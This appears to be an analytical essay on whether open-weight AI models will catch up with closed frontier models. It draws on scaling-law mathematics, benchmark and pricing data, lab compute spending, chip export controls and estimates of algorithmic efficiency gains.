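Forecasters who expect convergence think diminishing returns will close the gap even if open developers never get better at copying. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models this idea mathematically. It compares a frontier lab that keeps raising its spending with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows, and concludes that the two end up with nearly equally capable models.

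### How the gap in loss rises and then falls

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls with compute along a power law:

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−*α*) + *L*₀

- *C* is effective compute.
- *L*₀ is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. It is about 1.7.
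- *A* is a constant that sets the scale, here 1,070.
- *α* is the exponent that sets how fast loss falls as compute grows, here 0.155.

The term *A* × *C*^(−*α*) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still remove. Because *α* is small, the returns diminish steeply. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.7, removing about 30% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what remains. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times as much compute, and halving it twice takes roughly 8,100 times as much. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that OpenAI's 2020 charts of this relationship hide the poor returns because both axes are logarithmic.

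Now suppose that both developers start with a budget of $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ calculations. Each year, better hardware multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. Both developers get these gains, so the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of *m* = 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9 a year. The frontier lab also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows by a factor of *g* ≈ 14. After *t* years, the difference in loss is:

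Δ*L* = *A* × *C*₀^(−*α*) × (*m*^(−*αt*) − *g*^(−*αt*)) ≈ 0.85 × (0.81^*t* − 0.66^*t*)

Here *C*₀ is the compute both developers start with. The frontier lab's loss falls faster at first, which opens a gap. But the lab soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty, so the gap starts to close. It peaks when

*t* = ln(ln *g* / ln *m*) / (*α* × ln(*g*/*m*)) ≈ 3.3 years

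Gundlach and colleagues start the clock in 2017, when they reckon a $1,000 training run was still state of the art. Their growth rates then give these values:

| Year | Frontier spending on one model | Reducible loss, meek | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap in loss | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
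| 2020 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 2022 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 2027 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 2032 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

By 2027, the frontier lab spends more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, yet the gap in loss between their models is less than half its peak. Over the same period, the meek developer falls about half a year further behind each year, because it takes nearly twice as long as the frontier lab to reach any given loss.

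The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years instead of three when they use the value of 0.057 from the 2020 scaling laws. The frontier lab's spending can't grow at this rate for long, since five more years would take it past $100 trillion. But the researchers find that stopping that growth changes the loss gap very little, because extra spending already barely lowers the frontier lab's loss.

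### From the meek developer to real open developers

The leading open developers are much richer than the meek developer, and their budgets grow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If an open developer always has a tenth of a closed lab's compute and both grow by a factor of 14 a year, the open developer's reducible loss is always 43% higher. If the closed lab's reducible loss starts at 0.100 and the open developer's at 0.143, a year later they are 0.066 and 0.095, and the gap between them has shrunk by a third. But if neither lab uses its compute more efficiently, the open developer is still about ten and a half months behind by the lag formula.

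A small gap in loss is also easier to notice than it sounds. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens for the 2020 gap and about 80 for the 2032 gap. Eighty tokens is still only a short paragraph, though an ordinary reader would need far more text.

Their evidence from real models is mixed, and they call it inconclusive. They compared the best model with the best one that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, and the cheaper model's scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, caught up quickly. But a model that is cheap to run may come from a lab with an enormous training budget. They had only a rough proxy for training budgets, the number of parameters, and by that measure the gap looked "constant or diverging".

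The theory also assumes that both developers' models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns from, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds when developers use these methods. Leading labs now rely on both, so the assumption fits the models of 2026 less well than it fit GPT-3.

### Which measures converge

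In July 2026, the three researchers and two colleagues published a major qualification. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether models converge depends on how one measures them. They again compare the two developers, one of which multiplies its compute faster every year, and ask which measures of performance eventually show no difference between them.

The gap between open and closed models must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, provided that more compute never lowers the score. As developers of both add compute, their scores rise towards the same limit, so the difference between them shrinks to zero.

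On a measure without an upper limit, the two developers' scores converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also requires the measure to grow fairly smoothly in the long run.) Each developer's compute grows exponentially, so taking one logarithm gives two straight lines, which keep moving apart because their slopes differ. The ratio of the lines settles at about 1.9 with the growth rates above. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap is therefore permanent on a measure that grows exactly like log log *C*, and it widens on one that grows faster.

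Almost no useful measure grows as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. When compute rises a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ calculations, its natural logarithm goes from 46 to 60, but the logarithm of that goes only from 3.8 to 4.1. So in practice, models converge only on measures that have a ceiling.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the model's work after each portion that would take a human a few hours, and wants it to be correct every time. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, so she eventually has no reason to pay for the frontier model. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Tasks can always be longer, so he always gains from a better model.

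Both engineers could be using the same two models. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and the model must get every one right. A closed model fails at one step in 1,000 and an open model at two. Later, both become ten times more reliable:

| Measure | Now: closed, open | Gap now | Later: closed, open | Gap later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 100-step task | 90.5%, 81.9% | 8.6 points | 99.0%, 98.0% | 1 point |
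| Nines of reliability per step | 3.0, 2.7 | 0.3 | 4.0, 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Task length at 50% success | 693, 346 steps | 347 steps | 6,931, 3,465 steps | 3,466 steps |

Each nine of reliability is a tenfold drop in the error rate, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. The models' benchmark scores converge as errors become rare for both. But the open model still makes twice as many errors as the closed one, so it stays 0.3 nines behind and can handle tasks only half as long. Under the scaling law, twice the error rate corresponds to about a ninetieth of the compute. If the closed lab's compute advantage grew, the gap in nines would widen.

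Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. In their projection, a frontier lab and a meek developer both start at GPT-4's level, and the frontier lab's horizon doubles every seven months. By their formula, the gap in success on one-hour tasks falls from about 33 percentage points at the start of 2027 to about 13 three years later, while the gap in time horizon grows from about eight hours to more than 300. They describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

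The projection shows a weakness in the original derivation. If errors fell only at the rate implied by the Chinchilla exponent and 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute, horizons would double about every 20 months. The seven-month doubling is nearly three times as fast, so models must be getting better at long tasks for reasons that a formula for text-prediction error doesn't cover.

If an open developer always has a tenth of the frontier's compute, its gap in a bounded score eventually vanishes, but its gap on any measure that rises with the logarithm of compute stays constant. Fogelson and colleagues cite research that finds this logarithmic pattern in a general capability scale built from many benchmarks. The ECI is that kind of scale, so a constant tenfold compute disadvantage should produce a constant gap in ECI points.

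Having the best model can remain valuable even when a capability has a ceiling. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a tiny lead wins all of it. Fogelson and colleagues also stress that every gap of this kind widens before it narrows, so the eventual convergence may be a long way off.

### The plateau that forecasters expected in 2024

Some forecasters expected progress at the frontier to stall, which would let everyone else catch up. They had a good argument from the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which pointed out that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, and that no law guarantees bigger models will keep acquiring new abilities.

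In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that Orion, a large new OpenAI model, had fallen short on coding questions unlike those in its training, and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner quoted the report in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* and concluded that progress towards superhuman AI might be slower than its proponents expected. TechCrunch's *Current AI scaling laws are showing diminishing returns* (2024) reported similar views from several investors, founders and chief executives.

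The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Sumner that returns had diminished from the beginning, and that labs had planned their models using the power laws that describe this. He thought it would be news only if returns had become worse than those laws predicted, and the rumours were too vague to show whether they had. A model with only ten times GPT-4's compute should disappoint anyone who expected an improvement that requires a hundred times as much.

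In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted in December, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark conceded that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he argued that labs could now also use extra compute while a model was answering, as OpenAI did with o3, and that progress had if anything become faster.

Clark had a commercial interest in saying so, but the frontier has risen about 14 points a year on the ECI since the first reasoning models, which supports him. The forecasters were partly right about diminishing returns to the old method, but they were wrong about the frontier because labs added a new method whose returns had not yet diminished much.

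An earlier projection had gone wrong in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that increasing a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of its programs that worked from 65% to 75%. On that trend, a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90%. But the best result was already above those figures when CSET published them, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

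The steady rise of the ECI is, however, consistent with diminishing returns. If the index follows the logarithm of compute, each extra point requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, which is what Branwen meant. But the rise counts against the inference that diminishing returns will close the gap. Models have not reached a ceiling on this scale, and the score gap more than doubled between May 2024 and early 2026.

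New methods also restart the cycle that Gundlach and colleagues describe. In their account, the gap closes because both developers get diminishing returns from compute along the same fixed curve. A lab that finds a new method starts on the steep early part of a new curve, where extra compute still improves capability a lot.

### Ceilings of the test and ceilings of the task

When the best open and closed models both score 97% on a benchmark, they may be equally capable, or the questions may be too easy to show a difference. If their scores separate on a harder test of the same skill, the earlier tie came from the limit of the benchmark rather than a limit on the skill itself.

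The gap reopened when testing moved from school arithmetic to competition mathematics, the change that separates Cloutier and colleagues' first two eras, because the new tests left room for better models to score higher. Someone who had followed only the old tests would have concluded that open models had caught up for good.

Some tasks have a ceiling. Noughts and crosses can be played perfectly, and once a model copies every figure from an invoice correctly, a better model can't do that job any better. A user's needs can also have a ceiling even when the capability does not. Chess programs may still be improving, but as Fogelson and colleagues point out, any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Chess programs have therefore converged for someone who only wants to beat people.

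The same distinction applies to multi-step work, where models can improve further before performance levels off. Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks that require several correct benchmark answers in a row, and found that the more answers a task requires, the longer the richer lab keeps its advantage. Open models should therefore become good enough for short, routine jobs years before they do for long projects.

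### Interchangeable and cheap models

In business, the convergence view is usually a forecast about prices. If models are about equally good, customers can switch between them freely, and competition drives prices down towards the cost of running them. In *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, Jayson Lynch, one of the three original researchers, told Murray that companies should think of scale "as a short-term strategy".

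Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued this repeatedly. In November 2025, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there would always be a fairly capable open-source model (*Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, 2025). He said a model company could do all the hard work and still be "one copy away from that being commoditized" (quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth*). By June 2026, he was telling companies to look for lasting advantage in their own data and workflows (Waters, *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem*, 2026). Microsoft would profit if he were right. ProMarket compares his position to Microsoft's old strategy of licensing MS-DOS to every computer maker, which made the machines cheap and interchangeable while the software stayed valuable.

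Others have since come to similar conclusions. In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* (June 2026), the industry analyst Josh Bersin likened AI models to relational databases, whose market became commoditized in the 1990s. The investor Tomasz Tunguz went further in *A Change in AI Strategy* (October 2026), suggesting that models had just become commodities. He reported that prices had fallen 41% while usage rose 50%, and that OpenAI had cut the price of its small model Luna by more than 80%.

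Good evidence suggests that the leading closed labs have become interchangeable. *As AI Gets Cheaper, the Real Business Opportunity Is Shifting* (Jarry, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing four of them within 25 points on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. With a 25-point gap, people prefer the top model's answer to the fourth lab's only about 54% of the time. Customers also move their spending between labs. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that Anthropic's share of spending fell from three-quarters to about half during 2026 among some 120,000 companies using both Anthropic and OpenAI tools through one marketplace. But two closed labs can be close substitutes while both remain ahead of every open model.

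Data from Vercel, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one gateway, bear more directly on open models. Its customers have moved a great deal of work to them:

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| September | over 71% | about 23% |

The June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), and the September figures come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites Vercel. The two shares imply that customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones in June, and about eight times as much in September. Buyers would not pay that much more if the models were interchangeable. Vercel attributes the pattern to risk, with customers using cheap models for high-volume work and keeping high-risk work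 on frontier models. The price per token of closed frontier models rose about 12% in June.

Michael Watkins, in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (2026), compares AI to the car market, where last year's model gets cheaper while the newest stays expensive. He argues that any fixed level of capability becomes a commodity, but the frontier does not. This could be true even if the lag between open and closed models never shrinks, because open models can make older capabilities cheap while closed labs charge for the newest ones.

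Prices of the best open models have risen, which a simple commodity forecast does not predict. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026) reports that Zhipu raised its prices by 67% to 100% when it released GLM-5 in February, and that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 the same as Claude Sonnet, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the first open models to win significant volume at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. This suggests that buyers still pay for quality even among open models.

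## Whether rising compute costs will leave open developers behind

Open developers need the extra revenue from higher prices because AI is expensive to develop. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

A developer pays for compute for the final training runs that produce its released models, for the experiments that come before them, and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Most published cost figures cover only the final run, but rich and poor labs differ more in what they spend on experiments and inference.

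### Experiments cost more than final training runs

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses these filings and an earlier estimate for OpenAI to estimate the share of each company's research compute that went into final training runs. It estimates the cost of a run from the number of calculations, the speed of the chips and their hourly rental price.

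| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest goes to trying out ideas, generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. A lab usually tries an idea on small models and then tests it again on larger ones, because a method that helps a small model may not help a big one. A lab that tests 100 ideas, each with 5% of the compute of its final run, uses five times as much compute on testing as on the final run.

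Comparing only final training runs understates the gap in compute spending between labs. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs, but 35 times as much on total research compute. Compared with Z.ai, it spent 18 times as much on final runs and 23 times as much on total research compute. The true gaps are probably larger, since OpenAI's figures are older and its spending has grown quickly.

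However, a follower that learns from frontier labs which ideas work could skip the expensive failed experiments and pay for little more than the final training run. Final runs would then make up a larger share of research compute at followers than at frontier labs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

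### How fast the bills are growing

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

The compute used in a single training run has since become a poor guide to what a lab spends. Epoch AI found in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI could improve its models faster by doing more post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, only about three times as many as GPT-4 took more than two years earlier. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is nearly eight times as high as the one for GPT-5, although Grok 4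 scores lower on the ECI.

Spending on compute has kept growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The big American cloud companies are building much of the capacity. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, though some of that pays for future data centre leases and power contracts.

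An open developer would have to quadruple its compute every year to keep pace with Anthropic. If it only doubled its compute, its compute disadvantage would double each year. By the lag formula, each doubling would put it a little under four months further behind, if the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the open developer's efficiency advantage stays the same.

Costs could also outgrow what closed labs can borrow, which would slow the frontier and help everyone else catch up. Anthropic's experience suggests this won't happen soon. The company announced a $50 billion data centre programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, promised to cover part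 of the losses if the payments stop. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

Rising revenue makes such loans easier to get. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

### The difference in serving users

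Anthropic's lead over the two Chinese companies is largest in inference. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives these figures, and Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) gives the periods they cover:

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.32 billion |
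| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | $0.31 billion |

Assuming the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax on research compute and 11 times as much as Z.ai. On inference, it spent about 50 times as much as MiniMax and roughly 100 times as much as Z.ai, or more.

An open developer can do without much of the inference compute a closed one needs, because other companies can host its model. Lambert notes on Interconnects that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying one at large scale. An open developer could therefore stay close in capability with a much smaller total budget. But a developer that leaves hosting to others gives up revenue that could pay for its next model.

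### Whether Chinese open developers can raise the money

Lambert expects money to become the limit, and thought Chinese open-weight labs might have trouble raising it from late 2026.

Moonshot had no such trouble up to October. At the end of 2025 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion, which left it with over $1.4 billion in cash (The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*). By May it had raised $3.9 billion in six months (iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*). After releasing Kimi K3 in July, it sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion (The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*). In early October it closed another round at a valuation of about $50 billion. It plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, which could raise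 up to $5 billion (Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*).

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, in a round of over $7.4 billion that included about $3 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. By October it was close to completing a $12 billion round, up from an initial target of about $7 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax could already sell shares to the public. Investors valued them at about $56 billion and $33 billion in May.

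These sums are still small compared with what closed labs raise. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic $65 billion in May. DeepSeek's $7.4 billion would cover Anthropic's current compute spending for about ten weeks.

However, the gap widens only if open developers' compute grows more slowly than closed labs'. Moonshot raised about $7.4 billion between late 2025 and July 2026, roughly five times the cash it held at the start of 2026. If it could turn that money into compute, it could plausibly match Anthropic's fourfold compute growth for a year.

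Doing so every year would be much harder. MiniMax and Z.ai spent two to three times their revenue in 2025 and say they don't plan to become profitable for the foreseeable future. Anthropic was losing money at a similar rate but expected to be profitable by 2028. In July, Tunguz (2026) wrote that it was about to report its first profitable quarter. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot's July valuation of $35 billion was more than 100 times its annual recurring revenue in June, so its investors are betting on very fast growth. One person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that its daily sales had risen at least sixfold since Kimi K3's release.

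The evidence up to October goes against Lambert's forecast but doesn't refute it. He gave late 2026 as the earliest date, and by his estimate trouble that began in December would affect models between March and September 2027. Moonshot's listing will be a good test, because public investors will see the company's accounts. If Moonshot has to postpone the listing or accept a valuation far below $50 billion, Lambert's forecast will look much more plausible.

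### Whether money can buy enough chips

American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, however much money they have. An analyst quoted by Outlook Business argued that DeepSeek has no reason to match its American rivals' computing budgets while it can't buy the most advanced American hardware.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). DeepSeek had just released R1, and many people took its low cost as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that costs always fall and that labs spend the savings on more capable models. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from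 getting that many chips.

Amodei was right about the budgets, which now run to tens of billions of dollars a year at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's data centres alone hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power. But Chinese open models have stayed within a few months of the frontier on public benchmarks, so the chip shortage has not yet produced the large capability gap one might expect from his argument. He also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back Anthropic's competitors.

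China can get more compute by making its own chips, buying American ones legally, smuggling them or renting them.

**Domestic chips.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about half of what OpenAI has and less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower kind. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. In 2028, Nvidia should still have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, for roughly 100 times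 as much compute in total.

Huawei's chips also cost more to train on. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. But the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more than computing power for parts of inference. A Chinese lab could therefore serve users on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for research.

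**Legal purchases.** In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output this year. The effect depends on how many chips Nvidia delivers, which both governments can influence.

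**Smuggling and renting.** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* presents this gap as consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the B300's price of $40,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, compared with the 5.9 million Nvidia will ship in 2026. This is only one smuggling route, so the total may be much higher. Chips rented in data centres abroad are harder to count because they never enter China. MiniMax already rents all its research compute from cloud providers, though Denain and Wu do not say where the chips are.

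The table compares the main supply paths with Nvidia's total output in the same year:

| Path | Year | Compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei with stockpiled and smuggled memory | 2026 | under 4% |
| Huawei plus three million imported H200s | 2026 | about 17% |
| Huawei with Chinese memory only | 2028 | about 1% |
| Huawei with smuggled memory worth ten times the Chinese supply | 2028 | about 11% |

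(The 17% is a simple sum that counts the H200s as part of Nvidia's 23 million. The other figures are Epoch AI's.)

The two paths for 2028 differ by a factor of 11. If Chinese labs' compute differed by the same factor, the lag formula would give lags about a year apart. The real difference should be smaller, because labs keep their old chips and can rent others abroad. But memory smuggling and H200 exports could each change the gap by months, so whether it widens depends partly on how well the United States enforces its export rules.

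Even in the most favourable scenario, China remains far behind in compute, and no single open developer would get all the chips. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the compute disadvantage will hold steady or grow by 2028 unless the United States exports advanced chips in large numbers.

### Large open models, trained despite the controls

Kimi K3 is the obvious counterexample. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, its 2.8 trillion parameters made it the largest open-weight model in the world. Tunguz lists two other very large models from the same week: Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines.

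A model's size is weak evidence of the compute used to train it, however. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they need much less compute to train than their size suggests. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about as many calculations as training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about half as many parameters. Kimi K3's size shows that Moonshot had enough chips to train a very large model, but not that it had anything close to a frontier lab's research budget.

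It is also unclear whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 without restricted chips. A White House official accused the company of using them, and Moonshot did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 is evidence that labs can get around the controls, and weaker evidence of how well a lab can do without American chips.

A stronger counterexample would be a leading model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It does not rule out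 training on Chinese chips at a higher cost. The available clusters are also small by American standards. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the data centre will have the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028.

Well-funded American companies are a more serious problem for the argument that rising costs will leave open developers behind. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all release open-weight models, and neither export controls nor a lack of money need hold them back.

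None of them has yet closed the gap. Amazon's Ergo was nearly three times as far behind at release as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer has far less money. Either Amazon spent only a small part of its budget on Ergo, or skill and experience matter a great deal once a lab has enough compute. In both cases, a rich parent company is not enough to bring an open model to the frontier.

The best test would be to track total research compute, rather than the cost of single runs, at the leading closed lab and the leading open developer through the end of 2027. Stock-market filings from Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI could provide the figures, as filings from MiniMax and Z.ai did. If the closed lab's compute advantage grows fourfold, the gap on private benchmarks should grow by about seven months under the lag formula, from 8–10 months to about 15–17. If the gap stayed below ten months despite this,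 rising compute costs would not be leaving open developers behind, and better or faster copying would have to be offsetting the closed lab's added advantage.

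## Whether better algorithms spread fast enough to offset less compute

Open developers don't need a closed lab's computing budget to match its older models. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so it takes less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. But closed labs use the better methods too, so these gains don't automatically shrink the gap.

### Cheaper models for everyone, better models for the richest

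*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Cheaper hardware and better methods cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer gets a better model for the same money. By the time a small lab can afford to train last year's best model, the richest labs have usually trained a better one.

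The access effect dominates when performance on a task has a ceiling, as with recognising handwritten digits, which programs could already do with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Without a ceiling, the performance effect keeps the richest labs ahead, so they reach each new capability first. This matters most when a small improvement makes a model useful for something new, as when language models began to write coherently enough to power chatbots. The richest labs then have little competition until further efficiency gains let others build models with the same capability.

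This simple model assumes that all developers have constant budgets and get the same efficiency gains. But Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have increased their spending fastest and become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends strengthen the performance effect for the leaders.

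### How fast efficiency improves

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They looked at how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers only pre-training and its data end before the first reasoning models.

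In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to make a newer estimate. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute in this way:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The estimate ranges from one, meaning no gain, to 50, mostly because *k* differs among the three Llama generations. They tried to leave out distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs,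 so their estimate should mostly exclude gains from distillation.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured something closer to what an open developer needs. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any later model needed to reach capability levels that earlier models had already reached. He calls the fall in this compute catch-up progress. Between 2023 and 2025, it was 16-fold a year at the median capability level, or about 60-fold a year on an average he weighted by judgement. His overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

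Scher suggests that catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier because other developers can use an existing strong model to generate training data for smaller ones. They also know that the capability is possible, and may have learned something about how the first lab achieved it. The first model to reach a capability level can also use more compute than necessary. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of improvements in training.

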